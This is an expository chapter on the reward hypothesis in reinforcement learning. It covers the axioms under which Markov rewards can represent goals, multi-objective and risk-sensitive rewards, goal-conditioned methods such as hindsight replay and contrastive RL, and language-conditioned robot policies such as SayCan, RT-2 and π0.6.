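In a second experiment, they used the algorithm to design a reward for Russell and Norvig's grid. The robot's moves went sideways 35% of the time, and the two acceptable policies were extremely cautious near the fire. With the designed reward, a Q-learning agent quickly learned one of these policies. With the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it settled on slightly different behaviour. Neither reward is wrong, but they express different tasks, both of which fit a casual description of the grid. One advantage of the designed reward is that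 Alice had to know which policies she wanted before she could compute it.

### Rewards that depend on the environment

A reward that expresses a task in one environment may not express it in another. Abel and colleagues describe two environments with the same states and actions. In the first, action 1 keeps the agent where it is and action 2 moves it to the other state. In the second, the effects are swapped. Alice wants action 1 in state 1 and action 2 in state 2. In the first environment, this behaviour keeps the agent in state 1, so she can reward it for being there. In the second, it keeps the agent in state 2, so she has to reward being in state 2 instead. No reward based on the state alone works in both, although one that also depends on the action would.

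Skalse and Abate found that this problem is harder to avoid for a class of tasks they call "modal". These tasks concern what the agent could do as well as what it does, such as "Always be able to return to the start". A robot can satisfy this instruction without ever going back, but it violates it by walking through a door that locks behind it. In a known environment, Alice can list the states from which there is no way back and penalise them. But if the modal condition makes a real difference to the ranking of policies, no single ordinary reward expresses the task in every environment. Skalse and Abate consider this a serious limitation because much of the point of RL is to let an agent pursue a task in an environment nobody has mapped.

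### Five axioms

Bowling and colleagues studied the hypothesis by asking what conditions a goal has to satisfy for a Markov reward to represent it. They define a goal as a set of preferences between histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions. Because outcomes may be uncertain, the preferences also cover lotteries, such as a 50% chance of one history and a 50% chance of another. The goal doesn't refer to the environment, which only determines which histories are possible.

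The first four conditions are the axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice, and the fifth is new.

1. **Completeness.** For any two lotteries, the person whose goal it is either prefers one or is indifferent. This excludes values that someone considers incomparable, as justice and mercy might be. Indifference between an apple and a banana is allowed, but having no view isn't.
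2. **Transitivity.** Anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. This excludes preferences that go round in a circle.
3. **Independence.** If someone prefers A to B, they also prefer a chance of A to the same chance of B, provided the alternative is the same in both cases. This excludes some attitudes to risk. For example, it excludes preferring a certain £3,000 to an 80% chance of £4,000 while also preferring a 20% chance of £4,000 to a 25% chance of £3,000. The second pair is just the first pair with all the chances divided by four.
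4. **Continuity.** If A is better than B and B is better than C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. This excludes absolute priorities, such as refusing to accept any risk of injury, however small, for any gain in speed.
5. **Temporal γ-indifference.** Adding the same step to the start of two possible futures multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which depends only on that step. This excludes some preferences about timing, such as preferring £100 today to £110 tomorrow but £110 in 31 days to £100 in 30 days.

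The fifth axiom is easier to follow as a formula. Let u be the utility of a lottery, meaning a number that is higher for better lotteries, and let t·A be the step t followed by A. The axiom then requires

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

Bowling and colleagues state the axiom by comparing lotteries, without using utilities. If γ(t) is 1, for instance, a person must be indifferent between two coin tosses. One gives either A after a delay or B at once, and the other gives either A at once or B after the same delay. The person doesn't mind whether the delay applies to A or B, even if one future is much better than the other.

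Their theorem is that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there is a Markov reward r and a discount γ for which

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

The utility of a history is the reward for its first step plus the discounted utility of the rest, and the person prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility. Bowling and colleagues' version of RL is more flexible than one with a fixed γ because the discount can vary from step to step. They have also formalised the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

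The first four axioms are enough for a reward that can depend on the whole history. The reward for each step is the amount by which that step raises the utility of the history. The fifth axiom is needed to make the reward Markov.

The greenhouse task violates the fifth axiom. After a morning of watering, Alice prefers an evening of sweeping to an evening of watering, but after a morning of sweeping, she prefers an evening of watering. Under the axiom, an earlier step can weaken or remove her preference between two evenings but never reverse it.

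Bowling and colleagues conclude that, given their interpretation of terms such as "goal", the reward hypothesis holds for goals that satisfy the axioms and fails for the rest. In experiments, people often make choices that break the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which might suggest that human goals break them too. Bowling and colleagues answer that a goal is distinct from the behaviour of someone pursuing it. This is a fair answer when people make mistakes, but it doesn't address someone who sincerely believes, on reflection, that justice and mercy are incomparable.

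### Several objectives at once

Most real tasks involve more than one objective. An airport taxi, for example, should be safe, punctual and energy-efficient. Silver and colleagues say that one number can represent all three, because a reward can be a weighted combination of objectives. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues reply in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) that fixed weights rule out some reasonable compromises.

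Suppose a taxi company can choose between three policies. The first scores 10 for safety and 0 for speed, the second scores 0 and 10, and the third scores 4 and 4. A company that cares most about its worst score would choose the third. But no weighting of the two scores makes the third policy the best. If the weights add up to 1, the third policy's weighted total is always 4, while the better of the other two always gets at least 5. The company could toss a coin before each journey to choose between the first two policies and average 5 on each measure, but every journey would then be either very slow or very dangerous.

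Skalse and Abate proved a general version of this objection. A single Markov reward can rank all policies in the same way as a rule for combining several rewards only if the rule is equivalent to adding them up with fixed weights. Apart from degenerate cases, this excludes:

- giving one objective absolute priority over another;
- maximising the worst score;
- counting how many objectives reach a threshold;
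- maximising one objective once another has reached a minimum.

Constraints can violate the independence axiom. Suppose a delivery robot has to maximise its average earnings without losing battery charge on average. Plan A earns 1 and leaves the charge unchanged. Plan B earns 3 but loses one unit of charge, so the robot should choose A. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the robot follows its chosen plan or spends the day charging, which earns nothing and gains one unit. Plan B then earns 1.5 on average without an average loss of charge, while plan A earns only 0.5. The robot should therefore choose B, although the same coin toss applies to both plans.

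Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology. An animal has separate drives for food, water and social contact, and it values food more when it is hungry. They conclude that no single objective could account for its behaviour. This argument is weaker than their mathematical one, because a single reward can depend on how hungry the animal is.

They also make a safety argument. They compare the pebble collector to the thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine uses up all available resources to make paperclips, and argue that people could inspect and adjust a system more easily if its objectives were separate. That would be a reason to design agents with several rewards even if one reward could express the same goal.

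### Attitudes to risk

An ordinary RL agent maximises its average return, so it prefers a 50% chance of a return of 11 to a certain return of 5. A cautious designer might prefer the certain 5. Economists often model this caution by applying a function with diminishing returns, such as the square root, to the total return. The certain option is then worth about 2.24 and the gamble about 1.66.

Skalse and Abate asked whether a designer could build this caution into a new Markov reward. They proved that, for a discount factor of at least 0.5, if two Markov rewards rank all trajectories in the same order, the return from one is a rescaled and shifted version of the return from the other. The standard risk-averse functions transform the return nonlinearly, so no new Markov reward can reproduce them. This conflicts with Silver and colleagues' statement that a reward can represent risk-averse utilities,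 at least if the reward has to be Markov and the state is fixed. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that the theorem covers all trajectories, including many that cannot occur in a particular environment. In some environments a suitable reward exists, but designing it would require detailed knowledge of the environment.

### How far a richer state can help

Some of these objections disappear if the state or the reward can include more of the past. The cautious designer could record the total so far in the state and make the reward for each step the increase in the total's square root. If the total goes from 0 to 4 and then to 9, the rewards are 2 and 1, which add up to 3, the square root of the final total. Without discounting, an agent that maximises this reward is risk-averse about the total, as the designer wanted.

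Bowling and colleagues describe a similar case, in which the designer wants a high average return but penalises variation. The agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1. If the penalty is large enough, the agent should choose the number it didn't receive, so it needs to know what it received. They attribute the failure to the fifth axiom and fix it by adding the missing information to the state. In a variant of their theory, the designer observes more than the agent and calculates the reward from those observations, so the agent may receive a reward it couldn't have worked out itself.

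Adding information to the state makes learning harder. With four possible moves, there are more than a million sequences of ten moves, and an agent can't learn about each one separately. But a short summary is often enough. Recording the robot's last direction multiplies the number of states by only about four.

This reply works for goals that break only the fifth axiom, but not for absolute priorities, incomparable values or the delivery robot's constraint. Each of these violates one of the first four axioms, so no single utility function represents it, even one that takes the whole history into account. A designer who wants to keep such a goal needs several rewards, or a reward with separate constraints. Researchers have built RL algorithms for many of these cases. Vamplew and colleagues argue that learning from several rewards is the more general problem, since learning from a single reward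 is a special case of it.

### Reward as form, preference as meaning

Abel and Ho suggest treating rewards as a language for goals. Linguists distinguish a sentence's syntax, or form, from its semantics, or meaning. Abel and Ho likewise regard a reward function as the form of a goal and a preference between policies as its meaning. Doubling every reward changes the numbers but not the ranking of policies, so the original and doubled reward functions have the same meaning. In these terms, the 2021 theorem shows that the language of Markov rewards cannot express some preferences.

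This distinction helps in judging changes to a reward. Suppose a runner wants to finish the Boston marathon in under four hours and, to stay motivated, gives herself a reward each time she runs faster than the day before. She can collect the most rewards by alternating slow days with fast ones, much as Russell and Norvig's vacuum cleaner could dump its dirt and collect it again. To prevent this, she also needs to penalise herself for getting slower, so that the gains and losses cancel out. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out the form that such extra rewards must take to leave the optimal behaviour unchanged. In Abel and Ho's terms, extra rewards of this form change the syntax of the goal but not its semantics.

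Goals can be combined in ways that behaviours can't. Abel and Ho imagine a rat that has learned one route to a large cheese by way of a small blue one, and another by way of a small pink one. Averaging the two routes could take the rat straight to the large cheese, missing both small ones. To collect all three, it has to combine the goals and then plan a new route.

Abel and Ho compare Markov reward with other languages for expressing goals. Formulas in temporal logic can require events to happen in a certain order, and short programs can calculate a reward from a long history. A user can also give the agent a goal as an input, such as a target position or a sentence. Markov rewards are less expressive than many of the alternatives, but much of their appeal is that they suit efficient methods based on the Bellman equation. Even two goals with nearly the same meaning can differ in how easy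 they are to use. For example, "cook at home more" is probably a better start for a plan than "eat out less", because it is easier to think of one dish to cook than of all the restaurants to avoid.

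## Goals given to the agent as an input

An agent that learns from a single reward function learns a single task. DQN, for example, had to learn each Atari game from scratch. A household thermostat is more flexible in this one respect, because turning its dial gives it a new goal without changing its rule.

A goal-conditioned policy is learned, but like a thermostat with a dial, it takes its goal as an input. Researchers write it as π(a | s, g) instead of π(a | s) because the action depends on the goal g as well as the state s. A user can make a robot arm with such a policy push a block to a different position just by changing the coordinates. The goal might replace the reward, or it might only select one reward from a collection. An agent that needed goals but no reward would fall outside RL's definition of an agent as a reward maximiser.

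### The goal-augmented decision process

The formal model is a goal-augmented MDP. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning*, write it out in full. It has the states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor of an ordinary MDP, and it also has:

- G, the goal space, which contains every goal a user could specify;
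- p(g), the probability that goal g comes up in training;
- φ, a map from each state to the goal which that state achieves;
- r(s, a, g), a reward that depends on the goal as well as on the state and action.

For the robot arm, the state includes the angles and velocities of the joints and the position, rotation and velocity of the block. The map φ keeps the position of the block and discards everything else. The usual reward, in the form that appears in *ACDC* (2026), a paper on robotic manipulation, is

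r = 0 if ‖φ(s′) − g‖ ≤ ε, and −1 otherwise

where s′ is the next state and ε is a tolerance, such as 5 cm. The agent loses a point on every step that leaves the block out of place, so it has a reason to be quick, as in the maze with a reward of −1 per step. Other researchers use 1 for success and 0 for failure, as in *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (2025). This adds 1 to every reward and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, provided that all attempts last equally long.

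*Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of an Adversary* (2022) shows that a goal-augmented MDP is still an MDP by treating the pair (s, g) of state and goal as the state. The agent's actions change s but not g, and the reward depends on both. Any policy that is optimal for the converted problem is also optimal for the original, so any existing RL algorithm can learn it. Adding information to the state also lets a Markov reward express many tasks that it at first seems unable to express.

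### From Kaelbling to universal value functions

*Learning to Achieve Goals* (Kaelbling, 1993) presented an algorithm for goals that change while the agent is running. In a moderately large artificial environment with some randomness, the algorithm did better than Q-learning and transferred knowledge well from one goal to another. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (Matthews, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as learning a separate value function for each goal and updating all of them with every step of experience. This works for small problems, but even a grid of 100 squares, each of which could be the goal, has 10,000 pairs of state and goal.

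In *Horde*, Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011) gave a physical robot many small learners called demons. Each demon has its own reward, final reward, policy and rule for when an attempt ends. With these four functions, a designer can pose many questions about the same stream of experience. In a game, a demon that receives 1 for every move learns to predict how long the game will last. In a race, the runner's spouse might prefer a demon whose attempt ends when the runner gets home for dinner. "Control" demons learn how to achieve something, while "prediction" demons only forecast what would happen under a given policy.

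All the demons learn at once from whatever the robot does. This requires off-policy learning, which means learning about one policy from actions that another policy chose. Sutton and colleagues call every demon an independent reinforcement-learning agent, although this is a loose use of the word for the prediction demons, which learn but never choose an action.

A new goal still required a new demon. In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) replaced the collection of demons with a single network, V(s, g), that estimates the long-term reward from state s when the goal is g. They first found a list of numbers to represent each state and another to represent each goal, then trained the network to compute these lists from s and g. Because the goal is an input, the network can generalise across goals as well as states. If it has learned to value states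 for a target 10 cm from the edge of a table, it can make a reasonable estimate for a target at 11 cm that was absent from its training.

### Hindsight experience replay

A universal policy can in principle learn from rewards of 0 and −1, but in practice it may never receive a 0. An untrained arm moving at random will hardly ever leave a block within 5 cm of its target. If every reward is −1, the rewards don't distinguish good actions from bad ones.

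*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) presents a way to learn from these failures. It gives the example of a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right. The shot would have gone in if the net had been further to the right, so the player has learned how to hit that spot.

Suppose the arm has to push a block to within 5 cm of B, which is 30 cm along a line, but the block stops at A, 12 cm along.

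| Action | Position of the block afterwards | Reward when the goal is B | Reward when the goal is A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 cm | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 6 cm | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 12 cm | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | 12 cm | −1 | 0 |

The algorithm handles this attempt as follows:

1. It chooses the goal B and runs the policy with B as its input.
2. It stores all four steps, each with the goal B and a reward of −1.
3. It applies φ to the final state to find a goal that the attempt did achieve, which is A.
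4. It stores the four steps again with A in place of B and works out the rewards afresh. The second copy is a success.
5. It draws random samples from the store and updates the networks, much as DQN does.

The substitution is valid because the goal affects which actions the arm chooses but not how blocks move. The learning algorithm has to be off-policy, since the arm was aiming for B when it produced the experience used to learn about A. The algorithm also has to be able to calculate the reward for any goal. An ordinary RL agent receives rewards without access to the function that generates them, so hindsight replay moves the reward calculation, which Sutton and Barto placed in the environment, into the learner.

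Andrychowicz and colleagues first tried hindsight replay on a puzzle in which the agent flips one bit at a time to match a target string. With 40 bits there are about a trillion possible strings, and the agent gets −1 for all but one of them. DQN alone solved the puzzle only up to 13 bits, but with hindsight replay it solved it up to 50.

They then trained a simulated robot arm on three tasks, using DDPG, an algorithm similar to DQN that can handle continuous movements. In pushing, the arm moved a box across a table with its fingers locked. In sliding, it had to hit a puck so that it stopped at a target beyond the arm's reach. In pick-and-place, the target was in the air. An attempt counted as a success if the object ended within 7 cm of the target, or 20 cm for sliding. DDPG alone solved none of the tasks. With hindsight replay it solved all of them almost perfectly, although for sliding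 this depended on which substitute goals the program chose. The best choice was a handful of positions that the object reached later in the same attempt.

Without further training, the pick-and-place policy succeeded in two out of five trials on a physical robot. After retraining with small random errors in the observations, it succeeded in all five. The policy had extra help in training, where half of the attempts began with the box already in the gripper. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017) reports that hindsight replay always failed on this task without these starts. Andrychowicz and colleagues later found that the starts were unnecessary if some of the targets were on the table.

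The researchers also tried a more informative reward, based on the distance between the object and the target. The agent failed to solve any of the tasks with any version they tested, with or without hindsight replay. In some runs, the arm learned not to touch the box, presumably because a push in the wrong direction earned less reward than doing nothing. The reward based only on success gave less guidance, but it matched what the researchers wanted.

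### Goal reaching without a hand-written reward

Hindsight replay still needs somebody to write the success test, with its measure of distance and its tolerance. Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this by defining the reward as a probability:

r(s, a, g) = (1 − γ) × P(s′ = g | s, a)

The reward is the probability that the next state is the goal, multiplied by a constant. Q(s, a, g) is then provably also a probability. It is the probability that the agent is at the goal at a moment picked at random from its future, with earlier moments more likely to be picked than later ones. If γ is 0.99, that moment is about 100 steps ahead on average. For continuous states, both probabilities are probability densities.

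An agent can therefore learn Q by learning which states tend to follow which actions. Contrastive RL does this by comparison. The program takes a state and action from its store, together with a state that came later in the same attempt, and this pair is a match. It also pairs the same state and action with a later state from a different attempt, which is a mismatch. Two networks learn to convert each half of a pair into a list of numbers, so that matching halves score high and mismatched halves score low. With perfect training, the score is

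f(s, a, g) = log [ P(g later | s, a) / P(g) ]

where P(g) is how common g is in the data as a whole. Suppose the goal makes up 1% of all the later states. If it makes up 4% of the states that follow a push to the left and 2% of those that follow a push to the right, the scores are log 4 ≈ 1.39 and log 2 ≈ 0.69. The policy learns to push left. Dividing by P(g) doesn't affect the choice, because P(g) is the same for every action.

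These probabilities describe what earlier versions of the policy went on to do while pursuing various goals, not how likely an agent trying its best to reach g is to succeed. Eysenbach and colleagues proved convergence only for a version of the method that discards some of the training examples.

The agent never receives or calculates this reward, which appears only in the analysis. The designer still usually decides what counts as a goal. For example, the contrastive method in *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a known map from states to goals. This map extracts the robot's position in navigation tasks and the object's position in manipulation tasks.

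Contrastive RL also benefited from much larger networks. Most RL networks have two to five layers. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) compared 4-layer and 64-layer networks on ten simulated tasks, counting how many of 1,000 time steps the agent spent near its goal. The table gives results for six of the ten.

| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
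| Arm, easy pushing task | 308 | 762 |
| Ant-shaped robot, big maze | 61 | 441 |
| Ant-shaped robot, hardest maze | 215 | 387 |
| Humanoid, no maze | 12.6 | 649 |
| Humanoid, U-shaped maze | 3.2 | 159 |
| Humanoid, big maze | 0.06 | 59 |

The largest ratios come from scores that started close to zero. In the big maze, the deeper network multiplied the humanoid's score about a thousandfold, but the humanoid still spent only 6% of its time near the goal. The gain on the task without a maze is more impressive, because the humanoid went from almost always failing to succeeding most of the time.

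Performance often jumped at a particular depth. With 4 layers, the humanoid fell over or threw itself towards the target, and with 16 it walked there upright. With 64 layers, it collapsed near the wall in the U-shaped maze, and with 256 it vaulted over. Scores in this maze kept rising up to 1,024 layers, although only the two scoring networks were that deep. The policy network was limited to 512 layers because training became unstable beyond that. Training took about 3 hours with 4 layers and 134 hours with 1,024.

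Deeper networks were also better at combining short journeys into long ones. Wang and colleagues trained an ant-shaped robot only on goals up to 3 units away and tested it on goals up to 6 units away, on the far side of a wall. With a 4-layer network, the robot reached only the easiest goal, 4 units away, but with a 64-layer network it sometimes reached the hardest. In another maze, the 4-layer network's values seemed to follow the straight-line distance to the goal, through the wall, while the 64-layer network's values followed the route around it.

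According to *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), comparisons of goal representations usually change the learning method at the same time, so they can't show whether the representation or the method made the difference to control. Conventional goal-conditioned algorithms gained nothing from deeper networks, and contrastive RL mostly got worse with depth when it had to learn from fixed recordings and couldn't explore.

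### Learning about 512 goals at once

Hindsight replay reuses each attempt for a few goals, although most attempts provide information about many more. Someone who walks to the supermarket may pass the dentist, and also learns that this road doesn't lead to the office. The obvious way to use this information is to store every step once for each goal, which is very slow when there are hundreds of goals.

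Matthews and colleagues avoid the copying by changing what the network outputs. An ordinary goal-conditioned network takes a state and a goal and outputs one value for each action. Theirs takes only the state and outputs a table with a row of action values for every goal. Each step of experience updates the whole table, and the program acts by looking up the row for its current goal. With 512 goals, this method was only 34% slower than learning about one goal at a time. Copying each step 512 times was 264 times slower than using the table.

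Matthews and colleagues tested the method on Craftax, a game in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and explores dungeons. The goals ranged from collecting one piece of wood to standing next to the final boss. The table helped with many of the hard goals, but it often did worse than ordinary methods on easy ones, probably because the network had to divide its capacity among all 512 goals. They therefore used this network to teach a second, ordinary one. For example, the first network soon learned to collect coal, though not very well. The second network learned from its occasional successes and mastered a goal that it never achieved when trained alone.

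The best version of this combination outperformed every other method by a wide margin on the full game. On a simpler version with 136 goals, it was only slightly better than PPO, a standard RL algorithm that learned only about the goal it was pursuing. In simulated mazes, the table method did best in the smaller maze and about as well as the other methods in the larger one. The advantage seems to depend on having a large and varied set of goals. The set also has to be finite, because every goal needs its own row in the table.

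### Agents that set their own goals

In all of these systems, the user or the training program chooses the goal. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) surveys agents that choose their own goals. "Autotelic" comes from the Greek for "self" and "end". Such an agent invents or selects a goal, tries to achieve it, judges its own success and learns from the result. It can build up skills this way before anyone gives it a task, much as a child learns by playing.

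Curiosity alone doesn't make an agent autotelic. Many RL agents receive extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states or encountering something they failed to predict. Colas and colleagues put these agents in a different category because the agents have no representation of a goal that could influence their behavior. They define a goal, following psychology, as a mental representation of a future object that an organism is committed to approach or avoid.

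An autotelic agent comes closest to what the third edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook expects of computer agents, which is that they "create and pursue goals". Somebody still has to write the procedure that generates the goals and decides which to try next. Colas and colleagues point out that a designer can often make an ordinary goal-conditioned agent autotelic by moving the goal generator inside it. The same software could therefore count as an agent that pursues goals it is given or as one that sets its own, depending on whether the goal generator is considered part of the agent.

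Whether an agent is given its goals or sets them itself can depend on what counts as part of the agent, as in Qi and colleagues' system. A language model writes a short program that reads the current state of a game and proposes several goals, each with a priority. The language model also identifies the actions relevant to each goal, and a filter blocks most of the others. The filter is off at the start of training, strictest two-fifths of the way through and off again for the last fifth, because following the proposed goals strictly isn't always best. The goals come from outside if the agent is only the network that plays the game, but if the agent includes the language model's program, it sets its own goals, although it still learns from reward.

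### A label on a family of rewards

A specified goal is best understood as a label that selects one reward function from a family. In hindsight replay, each goal has its own success test. Colas and colleagues similarly define a goal as a compact description paired with a function that measures progress. The description isn't enough by itself, because the coordinates of B could mean "put the block here" or, if the designer reversed the sign of the reward, "keep the block away from here". Contrastive RL doesn't use a hand-written reward, but it still maximises one that the goal defines.

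Imitation is the best case for calling a goal an alternative to reward. In goal-conditioned behavioural cloning, a network takes an outcome as input and learns to copy the actions that led to it. Training does not maximise a return, so the goal is a label for a set of examples. Researchers can still score the policy with a goal-dependent reward, but training does not use that reward. Such a policy is an agent in the broad sense of a system that observes and acts, though not in the sense used in RL. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, this approach failed completely in some environments but was of some use for controlling an arm.

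The label makes a practical difference even when there is a reward behind it. Matthews and colleagues note that a goal-conditioned environment is indistinguishable from an ordinary one unless the learning method uses the separation between the goal and the rest of the input. Hindsight replay uses this separation when it swaps B for A. The separation also matters after training. A DQN network with fixed weights can only pursue the score it was trained on, but a user can give a fixed goal-conditioned policy a new goal, as long as that goal resembles those the policy learned from.

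### What a goal state leaves out

How much a user can ask for depends on what counts as a goal. Schaul and colleagues let each goal stand for any reward function, so goals can express as much as Markov rewards can. Most experiments use much narrower goals, such as a target position.

A target position doesn't specify how the agent should get there. The humanoid that vaulted over the wall met its goal, and so did the shallow network's humanoid when it threw itself at the target and landed close enough. If the robot arm knocks over a glass on the way to B, the reward is the same, because φ discards everything except the position of the block.

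This kind of goal also leaves out trade-offs. With rewards of 0 and −1, a block that misses the target by 6 cm earns the same −1 as one on the floor. A user who wants to save electricity could add the battery level to the goal and ask for the block at B with 80% charge. But the agent would then aim for 80%, within the tolerance, when the user presumably wanted as much charge as possible without taking too long.

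Upkeep is harder to express as a goal. A thermostat has to keep the room at 21 degrees, not just reach it once. A reward on every step can express this, and Eysenbach and colleagues describe their objective as going to the goal and staying there. But if the attempt ends at the first success, the agent isn't rewarded for staying. In Matthews and colleagues' training, for example, the agent gets a new goal as soon as it achieves the current one. The greenhouse robot's task is harder still to express, because watering and sweeping every day has no final state.

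Researchers have responded with richer kinds of goals. Craftax generates a new world for each game, so the agent never sees the same screen twice and a target state would be meaningless. Matthews and colleagues instead use conditions that many different states can satisfy, such as having five pieces of wood. Conditions on a single moment can't specify an order of events, so *Provably Correct Automata Embeddings for Optimal Automata-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the policy an automaton as input. An automaton is a diagram of stages and the events that lead from one to the next, and it can specify tasks such as fetching a key and then opening a door. Nasiriany, Pong and colleagues (2021) suggest specifying a probability distribution over states, with more probability on the better ones. A suitable distribution can represent any reward that depends only on the state, including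 one that trades charge against accuracy, but it is much harder to write down than a position on a table.

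## Robots: from target positions to spoken instructions

Most people would want to give a robot its goal in a sentence such as "Put the red block in the bin", which is much easier to write than a probability distribution over states. Around 2018, researchers typically gave a simulated arm its goal as coordinates. Many robots now work from a photograph or an ordinary sentence, typed or converted from speech. Training has changed too, and most robots that follow sentences learned mainly by copying people, without a reward. This makes them hard to classify under RL's definition of an agent.

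### One task, four kinds of goal

Suppose a robot arm has to put a red block in a bin. A user could specify this goal in at least four ways.

| Kind of goal | What goes in | What comes out | Who or what judges success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | The state of the arm and block as numbers, plus three numbers for the target | Four numbers: a movement in three dimensions and a gripper command | A distance rule in the program |
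| Picture | Camera images and a picture of the block in the bin | Motor commands | An image comparison, or a model that inspects the scene |
| Sentence | Camera images and the sentence | About a second of motor commands at a time | Usually a person |
| Sentence with a planner | Camera images and the sentence | A list of steps, then motor commands for each step | The planner during the task, and people when they test the system |

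*Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the Fetch benchmark, the standard example of a goal given as coordinates. It simulates an existing robot arm that has to reach a target position, or move an object to one by pushing it, sliding it, or picking it up and placing it. Hindsight experience replay had proved useful on much the same tasks. The reward is the usual 0 if the gripper or object is within 5 cm of the target, and −1 otherwise.

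This rule ignores rotation, so the block can land on any side. The coordinates also specify a fixed place, not the bin. If someone moves the bin, the arm will put the block on the table where the bin used to be, and the program will count it as a success. Adding words doesn't necessarily help. *LaGEA* (2025) pairs each Fetch task with a sentence, such as "Pick up the box and place it at the desired 3D goal position", but the coordinates still determine where the box should go.

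Instead of giving coordinates, the user can photograph the block in the bin and ask the robot to make the scene match. It is hard to decide what counts as a match. A comparison of pixels would penalise a change in the light, and a small missing block might hardly affect the result. The picture also shows things the user may not care about. If someone has moved a mug since the user took the photograph, the robot can't tell from the picture whether to move it back. The mug presumably does matter for the request "re-organize my desk according to this picture", an example in Google's *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5*.

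A sentence avoids both problems, because "the bin" means the bin wherever it is now, and the sentence doesn't mention the mug. But the robot has to connect the words to what its cameras show, and there is no simple distance rule for checking the result.

A planner is a second model that breaks the sentence into steps, such as "pick up the red block" and "release it over the bin", and passes them to the model that moves the arm. Google DeepMind (2025) describes its planner, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 (ER stands for "embodied reasoning"), as making detailed plans and calling digital tools. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) presents a successor that can judge from raw video whether an attempt has succeeded. If the block bounces out of the bin, the planner can have the arm try again. But the same model chooses the steps and checks the result, so if it mistakes an orange block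 for a red one when planning, it will probably make the same mistake when checking.

### From SayCan to RT-2

Google's 2022 system SayCan was an early example of using a language model as a planner. It had a fixed list of skills, each with a short description. For each skill, the language model estimated how useful it would be as the next step, and a value function learned by RL estimated how likely the robot was to succeed at it from its current position. The robot multiplied the two estimates and chose the skill with the highest result.

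Suppose the robot's gripper is empty. The language model might give "put the red block in the bin" a score of 0.6 because it is closest to the request, and "pick up the red block" a score of 0.3. But the robot has almost no chance of putting down a block it isn't holding, say 0.05, and a good chance of picking one up, 0.9. Multiplying each score by the chance of success gives 0.03 and 0.27, so the robot picks up the block first.

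SayCan's language model could only choose from the list. RT-2, which Google announced in July 2023, removed this restriction. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) explains that Google trained a language model, which could also process images, to generate the robot's actions directly. Lee calls this robotics' "GPT-3 moment", after the 2020 language model that could perform many tasks without separate training for each.

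### How a vision-language-action model works

RT-2 is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images and an instruction as input and produces motor commands. In the notation for goal-conditioned policies, π(a | s, g), the instruction is the goal g, and the images stand in for the state s.

Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, has built a series of VLAs that includes π0.5 and π0.6. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe how π0.6 controls a pair of arms:

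1. The model receives images from three cameras, the positions of the joints and grippers, and a request such as "make me an espresso".
2. It writes a short description of the next subtask, such as "pick up the coffee cup".
3. A separate set of 860 million weights, the "action expert", generates a sequence of joint angles and gripper commands, 50 for each second of movement.
4. The arms carry out the sequence, and the model generates another from new images.

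The subtask in step 2 does some of a planner's work inside a single network. The model updates it less often than the movements.

The rest of π0.6 started out as Gemma 3, a Google model with about 4 billion parameters, already trained on text and images. A VLA may therefore have learned what an espresso is before training on robots making one. To add the movements, Physical Intelligence trained the model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many kinds of robot, along with more images and text from the web.

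### Following a goal without a reward

*RL²-VLA* (2026) gives the usual training objective for a VLA alongside the objective of RL. In simplified form, imitation maximises

E[log π(a | o, ℓ)]

where a is the sequence of actions that the demonstrator took, o is what the robot's sensors recorded at the time and ℓ is the instruction. The average is over recorded demonstrations. RL instead maximises the expected return, averaged over the robot's own attempts.

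The first quantity only measures how well the policy predicts a recording, and the results of the robot's own actions don't affect it. It could be called a reward only in the sense that it is a number that training maximises. If the demonstrators dropped the block on the floor one time in ten, a perfect imitator would drop it equally often. Training with a reward of 1 for a block in the bin and 0 for a block on the floor would instead push the robot to stop dropping it.

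Like a policy from goal-conditioned behavioural cloning, a VLA trained only in this way is therefore an agent in the broad sense but not in RL's sense. It can still follow goals, so if the user changes "red" to "blue", a well-trained VLA picks up a different block. This example doesn't refute the reward hypothesis, because a designer could write down a reward that the finished policy maximises, even though the robot didn't learn from that reward.

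It is harder to tell whether a particular VLA follows the instruction. If every demonstration with a red block and a bin ended with the block in the bin, a policy could learn to ignore the instruction and still do well in the same scene. To test for this, a researcher has to change the instruction while keeping the scene the same. If the arm does the same thing whatever the user asks, the instruction isn't working as a goal.

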